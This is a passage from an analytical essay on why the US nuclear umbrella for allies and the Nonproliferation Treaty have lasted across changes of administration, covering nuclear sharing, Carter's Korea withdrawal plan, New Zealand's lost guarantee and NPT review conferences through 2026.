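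The nuclear promise is legally only a political commitment, which a president could withdraw simply by announcing it. It has nevertheless lasted about as long as US membership in NATO. The defence treaties help, because they oblige the United States to defend these countries in some way. But their legal force cannot explain why the nuclear promise has survived, since no treaty contains it.

### Why allies doubt it

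In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had little ability to strike American cities, so the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation for an attack on Europe at limited risk to itself. Soviet long-range missiles ended that advantage. Ford (2026), in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, recalls the "Hamburg grab", a Cold War scenario in which Soviet troops seize Hamburg and stop. The American president must either accept the loss of a German city or start a nuclear exchange that could destroy Chicago. The threat of retaliation does not deter Moscow if it expects the president to accept the loss.

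Charles de Gaulle, the French president, did not believe the American assurances, and his distrust helped justify a French nuclear force. Some Americans shared his doubts. Henry Kissinger, by then out of office, told an audience in Brussels in 1979 that Europeans should stop asking for strategic assurances that the United States could not possibly mean.

Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, reckoned that a five per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five per cent. Even an ally that is probably safe may want its own bomb. This helps explain why the United States has put so much work into arrangements that do little to change the military balance.

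### Bombs, aircraft and committees

The most visible of these arrangements is the stationing of American nuclear weapons on allied soil. The United States had more than 7,000 in Europe in the early 1970s. Independent analysts now estimate that roughly 100 remain, all of them bombs carried by aircraft. The long-standing hosts are Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey.

Some of the hosts also provide aircraft and crews to drop the bombs, a practice called nuclear sharing. American personnel guard the weapons in peacetime and control the codes that arm them. Under NATO's wartime procedure, the allies' Nuclear Planning Group must approve a mission, and the US president and the British prime minister must authorise it, before an allied pilot takes off with an American bomb. Sharing gives the hosts a part in the planning and a share of the danger. It does not remove the president's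 dilemma over Chicago, because an ally can refuse to fly the mission but cannot order it.

Nuclear sharing also creates commitments that run for decades. Germany decided in 2022 to buy 35 American F-35 fighters, largely so that its air force could keep carrying American nuclear bombs after its older Tornado aircraft retired. The F-35's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, therefore has a stake in sharing, but a small one, because the aircraft has many other buyers.

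NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966, after a more ambitious US plan for a fleet of missile ships with crews from several countries had failed. Few allies wanted the fleet, and Lyndon Johnson let it drop. The planning group instead offered allies information and a voice in policy, without shared ownership. Every NATO member except France takes part. Its senior advisory body, the High Level Group, met on 21 October 2026 in Helsinki (NATO, 2026), the capital of a country that joined the alliance only in 2023.

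The Asian allies had no such body for decades. The United States and Japan began a regular Extended Deterrence Dialogue in 2010. South Korea got something closer to the NATO model in April 2023, when Joe Biden and President Yoon Suk Yeol agreed to the Washington Declaration. Biden promised to make every effort to consult Seoul before using nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula, and Yoon reaffirmed that South Korea would not build its own. The declaration also set up the Nuclear Consultative Group, which gives South Korea more insight into American planning for a nuclear conflict with the North, according to Reuters' *US, South Korea hold nuclear deterrence talks* (2026).

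| Body | Created | Members | US nuclear weapons on allied soil | Activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Planning Group | 1966 | All NATO members except France | Yes | Advisory group met in Helsinki in October |
| Extended Deterrence Dialogue | 2010 | United States and Japan | None since 1972, when they left Okinawa | Met in Tokyo in June |
| Nuclear Consultative Group | 2023 | United States and South Korea | None since 1991 | Met in Seoul in June; next meeting set for Washington in December |

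### Do the weapons add anything to the pledge?

Political scientists distinguish two ways a government can make a promise believable. It can tie its hands, for example with a public pledge that is easy to make but would damage its reputation if broken. It can also sink costs, by spending money or accepting political trouble in advance, whatever happens later. Moving bombs to an ally's territory is mostly a sunk cost.

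Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) compared the two in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, using data on countries from 1950 to 2000. They searched declassified documents and other historical sources for every publicly known case in which a nuclear power had stationed its weapons abroad, and found 23. They then asked whether the hosts suffered fewer attacks than other countries.

*To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), a summary for general readers by two political scientists, reported a statistically negligible difference in attacks between countries with and without foreign nuclear weapons on their soil. Countries in a formal alliance with a nuclear power had significantly fewer attacks, and such an alliance deterred more than one with a country that had no nuclear weapons. The political scientists concluded that the case for keeping American bombs in Europe was "particularly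 weak".

Governments do not choose where to put nuclear weapons at random. The United States sent many to West Germany and South Korea because those countries were in danger, which could hide a protective effect. With only 23 deployments, statistical controls can only partly correct for this. The finding about alliances is open to a similar doubt, since most American allies also had American troops or the prospect of American reinforcements.

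Fuhrmann and Sechser's study counted formal alliances with nuclear powers as pledges, and did not test whether a president's explicit nuclear statements add to a treaty's effect. Their results are consistent with attackers inferring a nuclear commitment from a defence treaty with a nuclear-armed country. If attackers do infer this, a formal treaty would strengthen deterrence even though the treaties leave out the nuclear promise.

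The weapons may also be meant more for the allies than for the enemy. In a dissertation on American deployments, Sorg found support for the idea that the United States uses them to reassure allies and keep its sphere of influence, but not for the idea that it places them to deter attacks. Healey's two percentages fit this finding. If deterring Moscow is easier than reassuring allies, bombs in Belgium could serve their purpose of reassurance without reducing the risk of attack.

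### Carter's plan to leave South Korea

Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw ground troops from South Korea is the best test of what happens when a president wants to dismantle part of the arrangement. When he took office in January 1977, the United States had about 40,000 troops there, along with several hundred nuclear weapons. Carter had campaigned on bringing the ground troops home, and he disliked both the cost and the dictatorship of Park Chung-hee. In May 1977 he ordered the withdrawal, in stages over four to five years. Air and naval units would stay, and his officials assured Seoul that the nuclear umbrella would too.

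No law prevented Carter from carrying out the withdrawal, but few of his officials agreed with it. Major General John Singlaub, a senior officer in Korea, told the Washington Post that it would lead to war, and Carter recalled him. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, and Richard Holbrooke, who ran Asian policy at the State Department, resisted more quietly by looking for ways to slow the plan.

Carter wanted to compensate South Korea for the withdrawal of US ground troops with about $800 million of military equipment, which needed legislation. Members of Congress were reluctant to help Seoul because investigators were looking into South Korean payments to congressmen, the scandal known as Koreagate. Leading Democrats, among them Senators Hubert Humphrey and John Glenn, also questioned the withdrawal. Without the equipment the withdrawal looked reckless, and in April 1978 Carter cut its first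 stage to a single combat battalion and some support troops.

New intelligence estimates helped end Carter's plan to withdraw troops from South Korea. Army analysts had been recounting North Korean units from satellite photographs, and in January 1979 the press learned that they had found a considerably larger and better armed force than previously estimated. Nearly all of Carter's advisers now urged him to stop. In July 1979, three weeks after a tense visit to Seoul, he suspended the withdrawal until 1981. By then about 3,000 troops had left. Ronald Reagan beat him in the 1980 election and dropped the plan.

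Carter later said he suspected that the intelligence agencies had doctored the figures. Even if they had not, the timing was lucky for his opponents, and so was Koreagate. Luck explains only part of the result, however. A general, a defence secretary, a State Department bureau and several committee members all had responsibilities in Korea, and each could object or cause a delay. Institutional embedding thus worked against a president who wanted out, a situation that NATO has not yet fully faced. The process took two and a half years and relied on appointees who were willing to resist their own president.

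During Carter's term, the number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea fell to about 250 with little public argument, while his plan to withdraw troops met much stronger opposition. Giving priority to the troops made some military sense. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues that a small force does not deter an attack merely because its soldiers might die, but that a force large enough to change the local military balance can. Its evidence includes Korea, where the North held back in 1949 while substantial American forces were in the South, then invaded in 1950 when only a small contingent remained. The comparison is suggestive, though the United States had no defence treaty with South Korea in either year, and Soviet and Chinese support for an invasion also changed between them.

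Congress has since made another such plan harder to carry out. The 2026 defence act, which restricts troop cuts in Europe, also restricts cutting US forces in South Korea below 28,500 troops. It contains no comparable protection for the nuclear promise.

### Removing the weapons and keeping the promise

In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its short-range land-based nuclear weapons from around the world. He wanted Moscow to do the same before it lost control of its own. He then decided to remove the air-delivered bombs from South Korea as well, partly to encourage North Korea to accept nuclear inspections. About 100 weapons remained there by then. In December, President Roh Tae-woo announced that South Korea had no nuclear weapons on its territory.

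The United States continued to promise to defend South Korea with nuclear weapons after withdrawing them from the country in 1991. They would now come from submarines, or from bombers and missiles based elsewhere. The promise has since survived six changes of the president's party. North Korea has not invaded in that time, nor did it between 1958 and 1991, when the weapons were in South Korea. If only invasions are counted, Korea fits the pattern that Fuhrmann and Sechser found.

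Since the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, North Korea has tested its first nuclear device, in 2006, and some South Korean politicians have called for the American weapons to return. The 2023 Washington Declaration gave South Korea consultation and visits by American submarines that carry nuclear missiles, but it did not bring the weapons back. South Korea would have had less reason to seek a substitute if the weapons had been a mere formality.

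### New Zealand loses its guarantee

The United States has once stopped protecting an ally without leaving the treaty. In 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government under David Lange, who had promised to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. The US Navy refused to confirm or deny which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so any port that required an answer in effect shut out most of them. In February 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer *Buchanan*.

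The United States cancelled joint exercises with New Zealand and cut back the intelligence it shared. On 11 August 1986 the secretary of state, George Shultz, announced that the United States was suspending its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS "pending adequate corrective measures". The Senate, which had consented to the treaty in 1952, did not vote on the suspension. New Zealand put its ban into law the following year.

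ANZUS remains in force, and the United States still has obligations to Australia under it. US relations with New Zealand have long since improved, and an American destroyer visited in 2016 after the New Zealand government determined that the ship complied with the country's nuclear-free law. But no president of either party has formally restored its guarantee to New Zealand.

An Article II treaty thus gave New Zealand little protection once the executive branch decided that New Zealand had broken its obligations. The country also lacked most of what had slowed Carter in Korea. It hosted no American garrison and faced no army across a border, and few people in Washington had careers or budgets that depended on defending it. American officials also worried that Japan or a European host country might copy the ban if New Zealand faced no consequences.

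Lange did not want the nuclear part of the guarantee, and said that New Zealand did not ask the United States to defend it with nuclear weapons. Allies can fear having a nuclear guarantee as well as lacking one. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that believable nuclear guarantees can lead the countries they protect to distance themselves from the guarantor, restrict it or build up their own forces. New Zealand did the first two. An American promise can therefore end because the ally rejects its terms, and no American law could remove that risk.

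### Presidents who wanted to promise less

Later presidents tried to narrow the promise without removing any troops. It covers more than nuclear attack, since the United States has always kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first if an ally were losing a conventional war. In 2016 Barack Obama considered declaring that the United States would never use them first, but he dropped the idea after objections from several allies, including Japan, and from his secretaries of state, defence and energy. Joe Biden argued as a candidate that the sole purpose of the arsenal should be to deter or respond to a nuclear attack, but his administration rejected that policy in its 2022 nuclear review, after allies again lobbied against it.

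As a candidate in 2016, Donald Trump suggested that Japan and South Korea might be better off with their own nuclear weapons. Three weeks after he took office, he and Japanese Prime Minister Shinzo Abe issued a statement that committed the United States to defend Japan with both nuclear and conventional forces.

In all three cases, it was easiest for a new president to repeat the old wording. Changing it would have started an argument with several allies at once and offered no immediate saving. This pressure is weaker than the resistance Carter met, because a president loses nothing by repeating a sentence. But it has influenced presidents of both parties, which suggests that the wording persists partly because allies examine it so closely.

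### The promise in December 2026

The second Trump administration has separated the nuclear promise from the conventional one. In *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, the February speech that set out NATO 3.0, Colby said, "We will continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent." In August he told NATO ambassadors that he wanted their views on the review of American forces, according to Reuters' *Pentagon policy chief tells NATO allies U.S. wants European-led defense of continent* (2026). The Pentagon had also sent allies a questionnaire that included questions about their support for US foreign policy.

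Colby's formula of leaving conventional defence to the Europeans requires fewer American troops, but it may make the nuclear promise harder to believe. With a large American garrison in Europe, an attack would kill many Americans at the start, and a president would have ways to respond without nuclear weapons. With a smaller garrison, a president would have to decide sooner whether to risk Chicago to defend Hamburg. European forces could fill the gap if they grow fast enough. The formula depends on that, and on allies believing that the United States would still risk its own cities for them while doing less on the ground.

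In Asia, the consultations have continued with the same official purpose. Presidents Biden and Yoon created the Nuclear Consultative Group. Both were succeeded by presidents from the other party, and neither new government abolished it. At the group's sixth meeting, in June 2026, the United States and South Korea signed guidelines for protecting the information they share and reviewed plans for combining South Korean conventional forces with American nuclear operations, according to US Forces Korea's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026). Yonhap's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026) reported that the seventh meeting was due in Washington on 7 and 8 December.

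The group's wording has been less consistent than its meeting schedule. Its 2025 statement left out the usual language on the North Korean nuclear threat. The June 2026 statement restored it and, for the first time since the group's inaugural session in 2023, named the denuclearisation of North Korea as a shared goal, according to Herald Business' *Seoul and Washington push back against China's tacit acceptance*. Officials can drop such language without telling Congress, and allies have to guess whether the omission means anything. South Korea is also negotiating to take over wartime command of its forces from the United States. Reuters noted that this has raised questions about how the allies would coordinate nuclear and conventional plans.

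Japan hosted its dialogue with the United States in Tokyo on 8 and 9 June. The delegations, which included the US command that operates the nuclear forces, held a tabletop exercise simulating a crisis. *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministers' Meeting to Be Postponed* (2026) reported on 1 December that a meeting of the two countries' defence ministers planned for the end of the year would be postponed, but a postponement is weak evidence of a change in policy.

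Congress has mostly left the subject to the executive. In September 2026, Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill to endorse the promise. The *Reaffirming Extended Nuclear Deterrence Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) names South Korea, Japan, Australia and the NATO members, and calls the commitments to treaty allies "ironclad". It also credits the promise with reducing allies' incentives to build their own nuclear weapons.

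The whole bill is a "sense of Congress", which states an opinion and imposes no duty. It would not restrict spending or require a president to consult anyone before changing the policy. Congress could hardly do much more, since a law ordering a president to use nuclear weapons in given circumstances would be unwise even if it were constitutional. The bill would still give allies a text that both parties had endorsed, which they now lack. It will lapse in early January if Congress does not pass it.

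### What allies appear to believe

Allied governments rarely admit to doubting the American nuclear umbrella, because doing so could weaken it. Their plans therefore reveal more than their public statements. *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling*, published in May 2025 by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, judged that the American deterrent was losing credibility and that acquiring nuclear weapons had become a legitimate policy option in Japan and South Korea. Neither country has adopted that policy.

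In early 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which France could disperse its nuclear-capable aircraft across Europe. He added that France's vital interests do not stop at its borders. Some commentators saw this as the start of a European replacement for the American nuclear umbrella.

Ford, a former US official, argues that this description is wrong. Dispersing French aircraft probably serves mainly to protect them from a missile strike on their home bases. Macron did not commit France to defend other countries with nuclear weapons, and he rejected the limited, graduated nuclear options that American planners have long thought necessary for protecting allies. France would also face the question de Gaulle once put to the Americans of why anyone should expect it to risk Paris for Tallinn or Warsaw.

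The French offer is therefore better evidence that European governments want another nuclear guarantee than that France can supply one. They would have little reason to discuss a smaller and vaguer guarantee if they had full confidence in the American one. However, they have not asked the United States to remove its bombs, and they still attend the planning meetings. This suggests that they want insurance in case the American promise fails, but have not concluded that it will. In *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, Stokes (2026) writes that the French policy could strengthen European security, provided that Paris coordinates it with NATO and does not add to anxieties about the American guarantee.

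### What an unused promise shows about durability

No enemy has ever forced a US president to choose between using nuclear weapons to defend an ally and breaking the promise to do so. Deterrence may have prevented such an attack, or enemies may never have intended one. The lack of an attack is even weaker evidence of what a president would have done if one had occurred.

Presidents of both parties, including some who had wanted to change the promise, have repeated it, paid for the forces behind it and kept consulting allies about it. Maintaining the promise adds little expense, because the United States would keep most of its nuclear arsenal for its own defence anyway. Withdrawing it would cause immediate problems, starting with the risk that several allies would build their own nuclear weapons. The promise can therefore last a very long time whether or not anyone intends to carry it out.

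While Robert McNamara was defence secretary, from 1961 to 1968, NATO's plans relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first if a Soviet invasion succeeded. McNamara wrote in Foreign Affairs in 1983 that he had privately advised both John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson never to use them first under any circumstances, and that he believed they had accepted the advice. If he was right, two successive presidents publicly maintained the promise after privately deciding not to honour a central part of it, and the allies had no way to know.

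## The Nonproliferation Treaty since 1968

The nuclear umbrella gives US allies a reason to do without their own nuclear weapons, and the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) legally obliges them and nearly every other country to do so. Ireland and others had called for such a treaty since the 1950s, but the United States and the Soviet Union took longer to weigh the risks of wider proliferation and began drafting one only in the mid-1960s, Gibbons (2021) writes. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but in 1968 the US Atomic Energy Commission foresaw as many as 28 nuclear powers, according to Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*.

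### What each side promised

The treaty puts countries into two classes and gives them different duties. Article IX, as reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. Any other country that joins must do so as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has tested a bomb since then, as India has.

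| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear state to get them | Must not make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | No duty to accept inspection | Must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities |
| IV | Should share peaceful nuclear technology | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy |
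| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | Same duty |
| X | May withdraw on three months' notice | Same right |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, carries out the inspections. A non-nuclear state signs an agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its stocks and records to see whether any is missing. These checks, known as safeguards, can detect the diversion of material to weapons but cannot physically stop it.

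Article IV makes the inspectors' job harder because it protects peaceful nuclear work as an "inalienable right", and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* include an early warning that a country could legally come close to building a bomb and then withdraw from the treaty. North Korea did something similar, though it had also cheated while a member. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device three years later. It is the only country to have left, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*.

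A country that wants to leave the treaty must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Each country judges that for itself, so a government has to explain its exit, but this condition does not prevent it from leaving.

### How little the treaty asks of the United States

The treaty allows the United States to keep its nuclear weapons, replace them with better ones and build more. The United States may also station them in allied countries, because Article I bans only a transfer of the weapons or of control over them, and American personnel keep control in peacetime. The US position in 1968 was that the treaty would no longer apply once NATO had decided to go to war. The United States can also veto any amendment, since amendments need the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

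This imbalance is a simpler explanation for the treaty's survival than bipartisan support, industry benefit, treaty form or embedding. A president has little reason to leave a treaty that mostly restrains other countries. If this explanation is right, we should expect the United States to want the treaty to last as long as possible, to readily keep promises that require no sacrifice, and to be least reliable where the treaty would restrict its own arsenal or its dealings with friendly countries.

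The explanation assumes that presidents think the spread of nuclear weapons is bad for the United States, and some American officials have doubted this. Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, circulated a staff paper that recorded the view that an Indian or Japanese bomb could spread the burden of defence and let the United States do less. Donald Trump's suggestion in 2016 that Japan and South Korea might be better off with nuclear weapons rests on similar reasoning. The treaty would constrain a president who acted on this view, because Article I forbids the United States even to encourage a non-nuclear state to build a bomb.

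### Nixon inherits Johnson's treaty

Lyndon Johnson's administration signed the treaty on 1 July 1968. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty in September by 13-3, with three abstentions. Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate for president, wanted to delay ratification. His Democratic opponent, Humphrey (1968), accused him of supporting the treaty while refusing to urge the Senate to ratify it, and warned that delay could kill it.

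Humphrey was not a neutral witness, but Nixon confirmed his main point after winning the election. In his *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification* (5 February 1969), Nixon acknowledged that he had opposed ratification the previous autumn because of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, but now asked the Senate to act promptly. He also repeated Johnson's offer to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear sites, except those with "direct national security significance". This was a concession to countries that resented being inspected alone, though the United States would decide which sites to exclude.

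Nixon could have abandoned the treaty with few legal consequences. Only seven countries had ratified it by late January, and it could not take effect without the United States. His staff's paper considered an open break with the treaty and mentioned quietly killing it through delay as an alternative. But the paper acknowledged that it "had to spread its net wide" to find arguments against ratification, and judged the arguments in favour stronger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had unanimously backed the treaty under Johnson. Ratifying it would also give the new president a part in an early act of Congress with "strong bipartisan support".

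Some of the people around Nixon remained sceptical of the treaty. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told two staff members that any country with major security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. One of the two, Morton Halperin, described the conversation to Cohen and Burr (2006) for *Israel crosses the threshold*.

Nixon decided to ratify the treaty while asking little of other countries. On the day Nixon sent his message to the Senate, *National Security Decision Memorandum 6* (Kissinger, 1969) relayed a secret order that officials not press other countries, particularly West Germany, to join. In public, officials were to sound optimistic that others would sign and to say that the treaty created no new American commitments abroad, which kept Nixon free to decide later what protection to offer countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

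The Senate consented to the treaty 83-15 on 13 March 1969, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 16*. Republicans held 43 seats, so even if all 15 opponents were Republicans, most Republican senators must have voted for a treaty that a Democratic administration had negotiated. Nixon said in *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification* that the work on the treaty "spans the administrations of three Presidents". West Germany signed in November 1969 after its new chancellor, Willy Brandt, promised to, according to Time's *Improving the Atmosphere*. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970.

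Nixon was just as reluctant to press Israel, which American intelligence believed had a bomb or was close to having one. In July 1969 his officials asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, where his government stood on joining the treaty. Rabin replied that the matter was under study. Some of the officials wanted to hold back a delivery of Phantom fighter aircraft if Israel refused to join, but Nixon was "leery" of this. He discussed the subject alone with the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that September, but no record of the meeting has surfaced. Israel has never joined the treaty.

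The treaty survived the first change of party in the White House partly because few people in Washington wanted to defeat it, and partly because Nixon could ratify it without doing much to enforce it. The second reason supports the imbalance explanation. But bipartisan support also mattered, since a treaty that split the Senate would have required far more effort from a new president.

### From a 25-year term to a permanent treaty

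Neither the first American draft of the treaty, in 1965, nor the Soviet draft of 1967 had an end date. The strongest demand for a limit came from America's European allies, which worried about their security and their nuclear industries, according to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*. A West German official feared that the treaty would prevent German industry from keeping up with modern technology. Neutral Switzerland said that countries without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves forever if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arms. Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" at risk of bursting.

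Italy proposed a fixed term, with the number of years left blank. The treaty would then renew automatically for the same period, except for countries that gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The Soviet Union objected that this made leaving too easy. The final text set the term at 25 years and replaced automatic renewal with a conference, at which a majority of the parties would extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. West Germany had wanted a term of five to ten years. The Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker, who wrote the standard history of the negotiations, thought the drafters chose 25 years because the nuclear age was barely that old.

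The allies wanted a trial period because they could not tell how nuclear technology or the balance of power in Europe would develop. Such uncertainty is also central to the political scientist Barbara Koremenos's general theory of fixed-term agreements. But the clause may have given the allies less than it appeared to. Graham, the top lawyer at the US arms control agency, argued in 1989 that the treaty would continue after 1995, even if the conference failed, until a majority agreed otherwise. India, which had never joined, and Nigeria, a party to the treaty, both spoke of it as expiring in 1995.

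By 1995 the European allies had dropped their objections, in part because American protection had eased their fears. The opposition now came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, many of which complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Regular votes on renewal would let them threaten to end the treaty if the nuclear powers did not do more. But most of them also relied on the treaty for their own safety, so they "simultaneously wanted and feared" that threat, as the Acronym Institute put it.

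The United States led the campaign for a permanent treaty. Canada's proposal to that effect attracted 111 sponsors, well over half the parties, while Indonesia and 13 others backed a rival plan, which Malaysia, a supporter, described as a series of 25-year terms. With the result no longer in doubt, the sceptics bargained over what they would get in return. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes a package that Indonesia and South Africa did much to shape. It made the five-yearly review conferences stricter and listed aims for disarmament, including a finished treaty against nuclear tests by 1996. A separate resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, endorsed a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

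On 11 May 1995 the conference, under its president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, adopted the package without a vote. Malaysia protested at once, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Its delegate said that there was no consensus, that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome, and that permanence gave the nuclear states "a carte blanche". He added that the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970. The comparison left out the large cuts since the mid-1980s, but it was a fair judgment of the treaty's first 25 years.

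The claim about a secret ballot cannot be checked. Some of the 111 sponsors may have signed to please Washington, but more than twenty would have had to change sides to deny the extension a majority. *A subtle call to greatness*, a scholarly study of the episode, supports the Malaysian complaint more generally, arguing that the end of the Cold War left the United States strong enough to entrench a regime that was "widely considered unjust". The decision to extend the treaty removed the one date on which other countries could have voted to limit its life.

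### Export licences and inspection money

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which tightened the conditions for selling nuclear technology abroad.

Before an American company can export a reactor, the US government must conclude a framework agreement with the buyer's government under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress must have a chance to review the agreement (Kerr and Nikitin 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). The company then needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under the U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures*, the commission may not issue one until the secretary of state reports the executive branch's judgment that the sale is acceptable.

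American law is stricter than the treaty about safeguards on nuclear exports. Article III requires safeguards on the exported items and the nuclear material they are used to produce. The statute *Additional export criterion and procedures* bars major exports to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover all of its peaceful nuclear activities. In U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-242* (1978), the United States also offered an incentive, promising a reliable supply of nuclear fuel to countries with sound nonproliferation policies. By January 2019 it had 26 cooperation agreements covering 49 countries, the IAEA and Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*.

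These laws would stay in force if a president left the treaty, so they do more to keep the United States meeting its obligations than to keep it a member. They have also produced a group of officials and companies whose work assumes that the treaty exists. Graham argued that trade in reactors and fuel could continue in its present form only because the treaty assured sellers that their customers would not build bombs. The benefit to industry is mixed, because strict American rules can send customers to Russian or French suppliers. US exporters therefore have a reason to want looser laws at home along with a strong treaty abroad.

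The United States has long paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, which funds most inspections, and it also makes voluntary contributions. The NPT doesn't set an amount for either, and Congress must approve the money each year. An administration could therefore weaken inspections by withholding funds while remaining a party to the treaty.

### Disarmament and the exception for India

Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline or number of weapons. American officials point to the fall in the US stockpile from more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 in 2023. Critics reply that the United States still has no plan to reach zero. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) takes its title from this complaint. In 1999 the Senate rejected, by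 a vote of 48-51, the test-ban treaty that had helped secure the NPT's 1995 extension. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

In a nonbinding 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice sided partly with the critics, advising that Article VI requires states to bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, not merely to hold them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued in an American court for breach of Article VI. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2017, holding that judges could not enforce the provision. The United States can therefore claim to be complying without anyone having the power to rule otherwise.

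The exception for India concerned the export rules, which the United States had done most to build. The 1995 package had endorsed the principle that suppliers should sell to non-nuclear states only if those states had safeguards on all their nuclear material. India did not qualify because of its weapons programme. In 2005 George W. Bush proposed nuclear trade with India anyway. Congress changed the law for India in 2006, and in September 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, to waive its rule. The Senate approved the resulting agreement by 86-13.

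Supporters of the US-India nuclear deal said that it put more Indian reactors under inspection and won over a useful partner against China. Opponents argued that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs, and that a country outside the treaty had received the benefits of membership. The United States could defend the deal under Article III, because safeguards would cover whatever it sold. But the exception for India weakened the treaty's bargain with countries like Brazil, which gave up the weapons option and accepted full inspection. Both American parties supported the deal, even though it loosened the US commitment to the treaty.

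### Israel, Iran and three failed conferences

In 1995 the United States sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which helped win votes for making the treaty permanent. At the 2015 review conference, Egypt and other Arab states wanted a firm date for talks on the zone. The Obama administration objected to setting a deadline before Israel and its neighbours had agreed on terms, and blocked the final document. By then the treaty was already permanent, and the United States no longer needed votes to extend it.

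Russia blocked agreement at the next conference, in 2022, over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Ten days later, American aircraft bombed the Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, which were subject to IAEA safeguards. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the agency's inspectors.

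No article of the NPT forbids an attack on an inspected site, although its preamble recalls the UN Charter's limits on the use of force. The American strikes on Iran therefore did not clearly breach US duties under the treaty. They may still have weakened the case for accepting inspections, if governments conclude that what they tell the agency about the location of their nuclear material will also reach an attacker. An American official could answer that Iran provoked the strikes by failing to account for its material, and that countries in good standing need not fear attack.

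Both arguments came up at the eleventh review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States opened with a lengthy objection to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice presidents. The US priority was a statement that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. Other Western countries wanted the document to express concern about the IAEA board's finding. Iran and its supporters answered that two nuclear-armed states had violated international law by attacking the safeguarded facilities of a state without nuclear weapons.

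The final draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association that the American delegation insisted on keeping this language. Iran rejected it and complained that the final draft omitted an earlier draft's condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks. Article II already imposes a similar ban on every non-nuclear state in the treaty, but the sentence singled out Iran, and "never" goes further than a treaty that lets its members withdraw.

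The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the delegates, so nobody formally blocked it. In an interview with Chernenko (2026), *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, Russia's chief delegate, Andrei Belousov, openly pointed to the actions of Israel and the United States, though Russia itself had caused the failure in 2022.

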